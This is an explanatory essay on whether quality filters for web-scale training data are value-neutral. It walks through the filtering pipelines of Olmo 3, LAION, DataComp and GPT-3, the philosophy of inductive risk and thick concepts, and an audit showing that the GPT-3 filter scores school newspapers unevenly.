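# Whether "high-quality" training data is a neutral category

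## How web data is turned into training data

Training data is the material a machine-learning model learns from. It is text for language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and mostly images with accompanying words for models that recognise or generate pictures. Much of it comes from the public web. Developers run automatic rules and models, called quality filters, over the collected material to decide which items to keep, and they commonly call what remains "high-quality" data.

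Critics argue that quality filters encode the values, tastes and language of the people who build them. Defenders answer that quality is a technical matter that developers can settle by measuring how well trained models perform or how well the data suit a stated purpose. Much of the dispute depends on what the filters do.

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size in late 2023 at around 250 billion pages, or 11 petabytes, with three to five billion more added each month.

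### The path of a page and a picture

Suppose a bakery's website has a page with a recipe for rye bread. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, stores the page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. The HTML contains menus and scripts as well as the recipe. Text extraction removes the code and keeps the readable words.

The next steps vary a little between projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account. Its pipeline first checks the page's address against a blocklist of words that point to spam or adult content. Further rules drop pages that are very short or very long, contain too few letters, or repeat themselves. Another rule deletes stock phrases such as "items in cart" and lines with too many digits, so the bakery's list of quantities might disappear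 while the instructions survive. A small language-identification model then estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the pipeline keeps the page only if the estimate is at least 0.65.

Popular recipes get copied, so the pipeline next looks for duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, the pipeline cuts each document into short overlapping runs of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number that occur in either. If the result is about 0.8 or higher, it treats the documents as duplicates and keeps only the most recently crawled version. Finally, it deletes long passages that recur across the collection, such as standard page footers.

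The recipe then gets a quality score. The Olmo 3 team trained a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to distinguish question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. Pages score higher the more they resemble the question-and-answer text and conversations. If the recipe scores well enough, it may enter the final training set. The language model learns from this set by predicting each token from the ones before it.

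The photograph is processed differently. *LAION-400M* (2021), which documents an early open collection of image-text pairs, describes searching Common Crawl for image tags with alt-text, the short description that a site owner can attach to an image for people who cannot see it. Each image and its alt-text form a pair. The LAION pipeline dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image file under 5 kilobytes, removed duplicates, and then used CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image and a text match, to discard pairs with low similarity. The photograph would probably pass with the alt-text "dark rye loaf on a board" and probably fail with a camera's file name as its alt-text, however good the picture.

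Most pipelines resemble these. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a newer text pipeline, calls the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines "largely homogeneous". A page that is filtered out in one project therefore has a fair chance of being filtered out in the next.

### Why developers filter

Much of the raw web is of little use for training a model. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) lists privacy policies repeated across sites, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. For image-text pairs, the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) mentions mismatched captions, boilerplate alt-text, spam and corrupted files.

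Money is another reason to be selective. Training takes up most of the computing that goes into a model. For Olmo 3, the first and longest stage alone used over 90% of the total. The team planned that stage for about 6 trillion tokens, but its pool of web text still held some 8 trillion after the cleaning described above. Under a fixed budget, including one page means leaving out another or repeating another fewer times.

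Developers also filter because the resulting models do better on benchmarks, fixed tests used to compare models. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a competition that held the training code and computing budget constant and varied only the dataset. At the largest scale, a model trained on the whole pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs correctly classified 72.3% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Keeping only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores raised the figure to 76.4%, although the model now saw each pair several times. A stricter selection reached 79.2%. Part of that last gain came from favouring images that resemble ImageNet's own, but the average over 38 benchmarks also rose, from 62.1% to 66.3%. Random subsets of the pool brought no such benefit, so the improvement came from which pairs were kept, not from the smaller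 number of pairs. For text, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that each successive step of its pipeline raised benchmark scores.

### Score, threshold and pass rate

Albalak and colleagues break every method of data selection into two parts: a function that gives each item a score, and a mechanism that uses the score to determine what happens to the item. The score can be as simple as 1 for a text of more than ten tokens and 0 for any other text, or as elaborate as the estimated likelihood that a text is a Wikipedia article. The simplest mechanism keeps an item *x* if its score *s(x)* is at least a threshold *t*.

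The raw dataset is the collection as it stands before the filter under discussion. A group's pass rate is the number of its items that the filter keeps, divided by the number of its items in the raw dataset. Take an invented raw dataset of ten pages, six from news sites and four from personal blogs:

| Group | Scores | Pass rate at *t* = 0.5 | Pass rate at *t* = 0.6 | Pass rate at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
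| News sites | 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.69, 0.58, 0.33 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Blogs | 0.72, 0.55, 0.41, 0.20 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| All pages | | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Blogs make up 40% of the raw dataset, 20% of what passes a threshold of 0.6, and none of what passes at 0.75. Each document's score stays the same throughout, and only the threshold changes. A gap in pass rates is a reason to examine the rejected blogs, but it does not by itself show that the filter is unfair, since those blogs might be spam.

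Dataset teams set their thresholds in different ways. The LAION-400M team chose a minimum CLIP score of 0.3 after looking at examples. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CLIP filtering, notes that a later LAION dataset used 0.28, while the DataComp team kept the top-scoring 30%. This put the DataComp threshold at 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another.

A score can also determine how many times a page appears in the training data. The Olmo 3 team sorted its pages into 24 topics, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each, and sampled the rest at rates that rose with the score, so that a high-scoring page could appear up to seven times.

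### How much disappears

| Web text, after *Olmo 3* | Documents | Image-text pairs, after Gadre and colleagues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion | Distinct image links with alt-text | about 88 billion |
| After rules and the English filter | 38.7 billion | Downloaded | about 16.8 billion |
| After removal of duplicates | 9.7 billion | Raw dataset for the competition | 12.8 billion |
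| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion |
| | | Final dataset, DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion |

About one document in eighty reaches the Olmo 3 training mix. The model-based quality score accounts for only a small part of the loss. Length rules removed about 40% of the original documents, and symbol rules removed another 22%. Removing duplicates then eliminated three quarters of what was left. The last drop, from 9.7 to 3.15 billion documents, reflects both the quality cut and a choice of topics. The team weighted the mix heavily towards science and software because small test models did better with that weighting.

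Olmo 3's English filter removed about 2.4% of the pool. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset built from the same archive, reports that only about 40% of documents met the same 0.65 threshold for English. The comparison is rough because the two projects extract text with different tools, but it suggests that Olmo 3's earlier rules had already removed most pages in other languages, even though those rules filter by features such as length or symbols, not by language.

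The team spent roughly $11,300 on rented computing for the rule-based stage, including the English filter, or one dollar for more than 20 million pages. No one could read the pages at that price, so people's judgement enters when they write the rules, pick the classifier's examples and set the thresholds.

The "raw" pool of image data had already been filtered before the competition's own filters were applied. Gadre and colleagues tried to download fewer than half of the 88 billion links, and many of those attempts failed. They then removed around 19% of the downloaded pairs as unsafe, along with images that nearly duplicated their test pictures, and drew the pool's 12.8 billion pairs at random from the remainder. The final dataset holds about 11% of that pool.

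### A term without a definition

Papers on language models seldom say what they mean by quality. Gururangan and colleagues point to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, the OpenAI language model whose filter favoured text resembling a few trusted sources. The paper refers to "high-quality" text and gives Wikipedia as an example, but does not explain the term. Albalak and colleagues, who work in the field themselves, similarly write that some selection targets, such as a particular language, are well defined, whereas "high-quality" data is "quite ambiguous".

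More recent reports describe their procedures far more exactly, but the meaning of "quality" still varies within them. *Olmo 3* uses a classifier's score as the measure of a document's quality. It also reports that only two rules from an older set "improve dataset quality", based on ablation tests, in which researchers add or remove one component and compare the outcomes. The report also cites a finding that heavily duplicated pages tend to be of higher quality, a signal that the team knowingly discarded when it removed duplicates. These uses of the word may not pick out the same pages.

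### What developers disclose in 2026

Anyone can inspect the Olmo 3 filters, because the team released its quality classifier, and Gadre and colleagues published their code and an index of their pool. Commercial developers mostly reveal much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, three of which cover the methods a company uses to process data, their purpose, and how it carries them out. In the group of 34 indicators that includes these three and covers the resources behind a model, the average score was 9.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 points in that group, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The only item in the group that a large majority of companies disclosed was the name of their computing provider. The average for the whole index fell from 58 to 41 in a year, though the researchers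 also made several indicators stricter.

Laws have begun to require more disclosure. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the summary must describe any cleaning, processing or modification. When the first summaries appeared, the news outlet PYMNTS pointed out that the statute does not define how much detail is enough. The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both complied with general documents that named no specific datasets. In Europe, OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under the EU's AI Act. It covers the types and quantities of data used to train one of the company's leading models.

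Computing a pass rate requires both the filter and the raw dataset. Outsiders who lack either one must use open datasets or build a replica, as Gururangan and colleagues did by reconstructing the GPT-3 filter from its published description.

They concluded that filtering, which developers often treat as a fairly neutral preparatory step, "necessarily implies a value judgment". Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, likewise identify the definition of quality filters as a point where developers' values can enter a system unnoticed. The benchmark gains support the opposing view, as does the fact that hardly anyone would miss a page of shopping-cart notices. The bakery's recipe is a harder case, because whether it is kept could depend on which texts a team chose as good examples and where it set the threshold. These cases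 leave open whether "high quality" describes a property of the data or a choice made by its curators.

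## What it means for "quality" to be neutral or value-laden

"Neutral" can mean at least three things in arguments about quality filters. A criterion is neutral in content if a developer can define and apply it without judging what is good, important or worth risking; otherwise it is value-laden. A filter is neutral in effect if it treats groups alike, which auditors usually check by comparing pass rates. It is neutral among purposes if the data it keeps serve all reasonable goals equally well.

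A filter can have one of these properties and lack another. LAION-400M's five-character minimum for alt-text, for example, is neutral in content, because anyone can count characters without a view on what makes a good caption. (Deciding to treat short alt-text as bad alt-text does require a view on which captions are worth having.) The effects of such a rule can still be uneven. "Rye bread" passes with nine characters, counting the space, while the Chinese equivalent, 黑麦面包, has four and fails. A developer who applied the rule to both languages would probably lose a larger share of the useful captions in Chinese than in English.

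The quality filter in Olmo 3, by contrast, removed the same share of pages from every topic, so it was neutral between topics. Its standard of quality was still value-laden, because someone had to decide that pages resembling question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations were worth having more of.

A random draw is neutral in content, because it involves no standard of merit, and in effect, because every group has the same expected pass rate. Yet the resulting sample suits some goals better than others. It would help a team building a spam detector, which needs plenty of spam, more than a team building a homework tutor. Gururangan and colleagues argue that the beliefs about language that should guide a corpus depend on the goals of the work, so "there is no truly general-purpose corpus".

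Equal pass rates are also a crude test of equal treatment. Suppose 10% of the news pages and 40% of the blogs in a raw dataset are spam. A filter that removed exactly the spam would pass 90% of the news pages and 60% of the blogs. To equalise the rates, a developer would have to keep some spam blogs or discard sound news pages. The test could instead compare pass rates among equally good pages, but that requires a definition of a good page, so disputes about a filter's effect tend to become disputes about what counts as good content.

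### The argument from the need for a criterion

The main argument against neutrality in content has four premises:

1. A quality filter needs a criterion.
2. The data do not fix the criterion.
3. To defend a criterion, a developer has to say what models should do well, for whom, and which errors matter.
4. Answers to those questions are value judgements.

If all four hold, "high quality" is not neutral in content.

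The first premise is close to a definition, since a filter without a criterion would be a random draw. The second relies on the fact that people can rank the same pages in many ways. The bakery's recipe might rank high for clear instructions, low for resemblance to Wikipedia and in the middle for length. These are all facts about the recipe, but nothing in the page determines which of them should count. Similarly, it is a matter of fact whether two pages are near-copies, but whether copying is a defect depends on what one wants from the data.

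A corrupted file seems bad by any criterion anyone would seriously propose, which explains why so much filtering causes no controversy. A defender could raise this as an objection, but it does not refute the second premise. Where all plausible criteria agree, developers still rely on a value judgement, which they can safely leave unstated because everybody shares it.

Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. For example, to defend the rule that deletes lines with too many digits, a developer has to claim that the model's users will gain more from clean prose than they lose in price lists, sports results and recipe quantities. If the developer answers that test models did better on particular tests with the rule, someone can still ask why those tests matter. A team that doesn't defend its rule is still applying a criterion, but without stating a reason for it.

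The fourth premise needs a distinction from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes cognitive values, such as predictive accuracy and simplicity, from contextual values, which are moral, political, cultural or personal. Most philosophers regard cognitive values as harmless because they take them to be signs that a theory is true. A defender of filters could therefore argue that developers appeal only to accuracy, because they want a model that predicts text well. But a model's accuracy depends on which text it is predicting. One selection of pages might improve predictions of legal prose and worsen predictions of teenagers' messages, and developers cannot decide which matters more by appealing to accuracy alone. The philosopher Helen Longino goes further and doubts that even simplicity and consistency are politically neutral,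 but the argument about filters does not depend on that claim.

This conclusion is compatible with the factual findings, and even with every filter in use being excellent. Filtering by CLIP score did raise accuracy on ImageNet, regardless of anyone's values. But it is a value judgement to call the image-text pairs that passed the filter "high-quality", without qualification, because of that result.

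The encyclopedia cites Julian Reiss's argument that measures of national income are value-laden, since they count a country as richer when households buy a service than when they provide it for themselves. Two statisticians who follow the procedure will nevertheless get the same figure. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this replacement of personal discretion by routine "mechanical objectivity". Quality filters have it too, because the same classifier gives a page the same score whoever runs it. This protects against the whims of individual reviewers, and defenders of the filters are right to value it. But it doesn't answer the argument above, which is about how people choose a criterion in the first place.

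### Two claims that need more evidence

The four premises do not establish a further claim that critics often make, that the criteria in use favour the language and taste of the people who chose them. An English-speaking team that builds a model for Yoruba speakers and keeps only Yoruba pages has made a value judgement against its own language. Conversely, the five-character rule would favour alphabetic scripts even if nobody on the team had thought about scripts.

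To support the empirical claim, a critic needs evidence that pass rates are unequal, that the rejected items were not simply worse, and that the pattern is linked to the makers' own preferences. *Who's in and who's out?* provides some evidence of the first for CLIP filtering. The audit found higher rates of exclusion for data relating to several imputed groups, which the auditors inferred from names, words and images because nobody had recorded them. This finding bears directly on whether the filtering is neutral in effect, but attributing the pattern to the makers' taste requires separate evidence about the makers.

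A stronger claim is that every filter encodes an ideology. Gururangan and colleagues write that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some language ideology, an often unspoken belief about which ways of using language are correct or valuable. *Who's in and who's out?* applies the idea to image-text pairs and concludes that "data filtering must encode a specific ideology" about what counts as good data.

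How much this claim adds depends on what "ideology" means. If it means any belief about which items are worth having, the claim restates the argument from the need for a criterion. If it means a connected set of beliefs that justifies a social arrangement, the claim is much harder to defend for all filters. Removing corrupted image files, for example, reflects a preference but hardly a world view. An audit of one filter cannot settle the matter either, because a different filter might avoid the same pattern.

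### The value-free ideal

Defenders have a good reply to the four premises, and philosophers developed a version of it long before people began filtering web data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the value-free ideal as the view that scientists should minimise the influence of contextual values when they gather evidence and assess theories. A companion thesis is that they can, at least in principle, do this work without making any contextual value judgements. Neither doctrine excludes values from science altogether, and almost everyone accepts that values guide the choice of research problems and the use of results.

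The same division could apply to filters. A company's leaders make a value judgement when they decide what its model is for. Engineers then find out which pages help to produce such a model, which is a technical question with a right answer. On this view, the third and fourth premises are true, but they describe the leaders' decision, which comes before the filtering.

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought replies of this kind had considerable force. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) reviewed the usual arguments that science involves values: people have to decide to have a science at all, scientists must choose among problems, and scientists are human and have preferences. He found these arguments "too frail" because an opponent could always place the value judgement outside science proper. He looked instead for a value judgement that scientists cannot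 avoid while doing the scientific work itself.

### Inductive risk

Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statistical conventions do not remove this choice. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find, and someone had to judge that rate acceptable.

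Carl Hempel later named this chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that the risk arises well before anyone accepts a theory, when scientists choose methods and describe their data. One example is a 1978 study that regulators relied on heavily, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree and took a majority vote.

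A pathologist who reads every borderline slide as harmless will miss some cancers, and the public may get too little protection. Reading them all as malignant will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for needless regulation. The slides alone do not determine which tendency is preferable. Douglas adds that scientists run the same kind of risk when they decide whether to keep data or discard them as unreliable. Quality filters make billions of similar decisions about what to keep as training data.

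### From costs to a threshold

A filter can go wrong in two ways: it can keep junk or lose something good. Let *p* be the probability that a page is good, *J* the cost of keeping a page of junk, and *L* the cost of losing a good page. Keeping the page does harm only if it is junk, so the expected cost of keeping it is (1 − *p*) × *J*. The expected cost of discarding it is *p* × *L*. A developer who follows what Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion picks the option with the better expected outcome, and so keeps the page when

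(1 − *p*) × *J* < *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *J* / (*J* + *L*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If losing a good page is four times as bad as keeping a junk one, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If keeping a junk page is four times as bad, it rises to 0.8. The table applies these thresholds to the invented raw dataset of six news pages and four blogs, treating each page's score as its probability of being good.

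| Judgement about costs | Threshold | News pages kept | Blogs kept | Expected junk pages kept | Expected good pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a good page is four times worse | 0.2 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Both errors are equally bad | 0.5 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1.94 | 0.94 |
| Keeping junk is four times worse | 0.8 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

(One blog scores exactly 0.20. At the threshold itself the two expected costs are equal, and the table counts the page as kept.)

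The scores are the same and the arithmetic is correct in every row. The rows differ only in which mistake is judged to be worse, and here that judgment decides whether the model is trained on all of the blogs or none. The formula also shows that a single threshold for the whole dataset assumes a given mistake does the same harm whichever page it affects. This is doubtful for a language with few pages online. Losing a good page in that language does more harm than losing one more English report of a football match, because the page is harder to replace, while a page of spam does about the same harm in either language.

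A more accurate classifier can shrink the problem by moving most probabilities close to 0 or 1, which reduces both kinds of error. Douglas makes the same point about larger animal studies, but notes that a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. Douglas also thinks scientists gain little by weighing the consequences of error when the uncertainty is very small. For example, a page of shopping-cart notices with a 0.001 probability of being good should be removed unless losing a good page is more than 999 times as bad as keeping a junk one. Inductive risk therefore matters most for pages in the middle range, and the bakery's recipe may well be one of them.

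Developers seldom write down values for *J* and *L*, and most of their scores are not probabilities. A CLIP score of 0.3, for example, is a degree of similarity and doesn't show how likely the pair is to be good. Teams often choose thresholds by trying several and comparing the trained models on selected tests. This procedure still weights each error by how much it lowers the average test score, so a mistake that affects no test gets no weight.

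Some engineers adopt a customary threshold. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that scientists, by joining a profession, commit themselves to its standards of inference, which leaves the individual no room for ethical judgement. An engineer who uses the familiar 0.65 threshold for identifying English could make the same argument. This is a fair defence of the engineer, but it does not show that the threshold is neutral, because a community can also give too much or too little weight to one kind of error.

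### Scores without verdicts

Richard Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each hypothesis is and let others decide how to act. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey, but not nearly high enough for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would fail one of them, but each can combine a reported probability with the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

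Applied to filters, the proposal is to publish every item's score and let users set their own thresholds. This has clear advantages, since a team that accepts some junk in return for wider coverage could set 0.2, and a team building a product for young children could set 0.8. The vaccine example also counts against having one "high-quality" dataset for everybody. Jeffrey considered whether scientists might always apply the strictest user's standard, and answered that the result would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

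Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. But he listed Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own position, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

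A more practical rejoinder for filters follows from Douglas's account of the earlier stages of research. By the time a score exists, a team has already chosen the examples of good text, settled the borderline cases and removed whatever its earlier rules excluded. Users cannot reverse those decisions by moving the threshold, because that changes which pages are kept but not how they are ranked. In the invented dataset, anyone who wants the blog that scored 0.41 must also take all five news pages that scored higher. A user who thinks the blog is better than any of them needs a different score. The philosopher Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can largely avoid contextual value judgements if they express their uncertainty carefully, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not address judgements at earlier stages of inquiry.

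Someone must also eventually decide which data to use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was defective, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Model developers are in a similar position. They can publish scores for other developers to use, but to train a model they must decide whether to include each page or how often to repeat it. People who use the finished chatbot inherit those choices and cannot set their own threshold. Publishing scores therefore lets other developers make one value judgement themselves, the choice of threshold, but doesn't remove the judgements already built into the scores.

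### Is "quality" a thick concept?

In Rudner's example, a drug either contains a lethal amount of poison or does not, and values affect only how sure one should be before accepting an answer. The hypothesis "this page is good" is different because "good" is an evaluative word. The threshold formula takes the probability that a page is good as an input, so it does not define "good".

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both evaluates and describes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling someone courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Thin concepts such as good and wrong evaluate with little or no description. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985, described thick concepts as "action-guiding", because they typically give people reasons to act, and "guided by the world", because whether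 they apply depends on the facts.

On its own, "high quality" looks like a thin term, one that commends a thing without describing it. A high-quality violin has little in common with high-quality gravel. "High-quality training data" is closer to "a good knife", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* classes as an evaluation in a certain respect. Whether such phrases work like true thick concepts is controversial. People broadly agree about what knives are for, but they agree much less about what a general-purpose language model is for, so the developer has to decide more of what "high-quality" means.

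Among people who build datasets, the phrase may have acquired a thicker meaning, something like "fluent, informative, carefully edited and therefore worth learning from". If so, a defender might hope to derive the evaluation from the facts. Philippa Foot argued this way about rudeness. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and "rude" is a term of criticism. By the same reasoning, anyone who accepts that a page is fluent, informative and carefully edited would have to accept that it is high-quality.

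Critics of Foot usually answer by pointing to words that express values many people reject. One can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and still decline to condemn it as "lewd". One can also agree that a page is in formal, edited English and deny that this makes it better than a forum post in dialect. Foot's supporters can respond that a word may apply even if someone is unwilling to use it, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever one prefers to call it. But then the word applies only in its descriptive sense, and a speaker can use it without approving of anything.

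John McDowell held that an outsider who cannot enter, even in imagination, into the values behind a word such as "chaste" could not work out how insiders would apply it to new cases. If he is right, no list of neutral features picks out the same things as the word does. A classifier has no values and sorts new pages by their wording alone, but its accuracy does not show that McDowell was wrong. The replica of the GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues built could tell books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from ordinary web text with about 92% accuracy. That figure measures how well the classifier recognises sources that people had already decided were good. Only someone who understands their reasons can spot the new pages that it gets wrong.

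Some philosophers think the evaluation that a thick term conveys is not part of its meaning. On Pekka Väyrynen's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, the evaluation belongs to the background that speakers normally take for granted, and it is discussed only when somebody challenges it. This fits how technical reports use "high-quality". When a team writes that it trained a model on high-quality data, the main point is what the team did, and the team doesn't discuss its approval of the data. Readers pick up the approval whether it is part of the meaning or part of the background.

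A last possibility is that "high-quality" has two separate senses. Philosophers have noticed this with "artist", which can mean someone who makes sculptures for a living or someone who lives up to what an artist should be. In a technical sense, "high-quality" can mean just that a page's score reached the threshold. That sense is neutral in content, and one can call a high-quality page worthless without contradiction. In the ordinary sense, calling a page high-quality recommends it. Only the ordinary sense gives a reason to train on the page, and it depends on a view about what the model should do and for whom. A defence of neutrality therefore fails if it uses the technical sense to show that quality is a matter of measurement and the ordinary sense to show that developers should keep whatever scores well.

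## Quality as resemblance to trusted text

One common way to measure whether text is "high-quality" is to choose a body of text that people already trust, called a reference corpus, and score all other pages by how closely they resemble it. Developers who use this method don't have to define good writing, because they use the corpus as their example of it.

### The GPT-3 filter

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the best-known filter of this kind, a classifier for finding the better pages in Common Crawl. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Its negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl.

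The classifier looks only at which words a page contains. The software assigns each word to one of a fixed number of slots and counts the words in each slot. During training, a slot gets a positive weight if its words are more common in the trusted text and a negative weight if they are more common in the crawl. To score a new page, the classifier multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

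score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. The score estimates the probability that the page came from the trusted collections rather than the crawl, which is different from the probability that the page is good. A negative label records only where a page was found, so an excellent essay in the random sample from Common Crawl counts as a negative example.

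The GPT-3 team did not apply a fixed threshold. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. With the team's setting, α = 9, the chance of keeping a page is

(2 − score)^(−9)

The filter always keeps a page that scores 1. The chance of keeping a page falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. The team wanted mostly high-scoring pages, along with a few that were unlike the reference corpus. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original size.

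Other developers copied the method with different settings. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an open training dataset, reports that a similar classifier would have kept 6% of pages at α = 9. The Pile's developers chose α = 3, which kept 24%, because that gave them the amount of text they needed.

### An audit with school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues opened the dispute over these filters in 2022. They had reason to expect a filter built on these sources to favour some writers over others. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the three largest sources were the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. Reddit users' votes determined which links qualified, and in 2016 those users were 71% male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Wikipedia has relatively few editors from rural areas.

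To test the filter, the researchers applied their replica to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers exist across the country, and each can be matched to census data about its area.

The scores depended heavily on subject and style. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher, after the researchers allowed for length and pronouns. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9. A chatty interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, while a report on American football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike advertising campaign scored 0.99.

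The researchers then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and used a regression to estimate how that average changes with one feature when the others stay the same. The table applies their coefficients to two invented public schools with the same student-teacher ratio.

| Feature | Coefficient | School A | School B | A's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of county population in rural areas | −0.069 | 5% | 75% | 4.8 |
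| Share of adults with a bachelor's degree | 0.059 | 60% | 15% | 2.7 |
| Median home value, per doubling | 0.010 | $640,000 | $80,000 | 3.0 |
| Number of students, per doubling | 0.006 | 2,000 | 250 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | | 12.3 |

A home value of $640,000 is three doublings of $80,000, so School A gains 3 × 0.010, or 0.03. With 16 students per teacher at both schools, the full equation predicts average scores of about 0.35 for School A and 0.23 for School B.

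Each feature has a small effect, but the effects add up. If every article scored its school's average, the GPT-3 rule would keep about 1.1% of School A's articles and 0.6% of School B's. The real rates could be quite different, because individual scores range from almost 0 to almost 1 and most of the articles kept have scores near the top of that range.

The regression has an R² of 0.14, so the features account for 14% of the variation between schools' average scores. Many rural schools will therefore outscore urban ones. The features also overlap. When the researchers added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, it had a strong negative association with the scores, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant. In another version that included students' race, the coefficients for the shares of Black and Hispanic students were small and not significant.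 Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, other things being equal, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on privilege.

The sample is also limited to one genre, written by amateurs at schools that used a particular website template. The regression on schools does not control for topic. Students in wealthy suburbs may write more about elections and less about the prom, which could produce part of the gap.

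### Comparison with other standards of quality

A defender of the filter could argue that the gap exists because the articles from wealthier schools are better. Gururangan and colleagues did not have anyone grade the articles, but they compared the filter with three human standards of quality.

The first was factual reliability. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. One article, which claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death, scored 0.93.

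The second test used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks, at 0.12, and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, and essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05.

The researchers also scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, an American award for journalism and literature. Non-fiction and novels did well, but prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

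The human standards have their own biases, as the researchers acknowledge. Between 1918 and 2016, 84% of Pulitzer Prizes went to white authors and 84% to men. A defender of the filter can also point out that nobody designed it to check facts or mark exams. That is fair, but if the score does not track truth, command of English or literary merit, it measures resemblance to the reference corpus, and a developer needs a separate reason to call that resemblance "quality".

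### Language ideology

Gururangan and colleagues describe the filter as encoding a language ideology, the sociolinguistic term for widely shared beliefs that justify how a society uses and ranks language. One example is the belief that a standard variety of a language is inherently clearer or more correct than its dialects. Linguists have documented how that belief leads people to look down on those who speak English as a second language.

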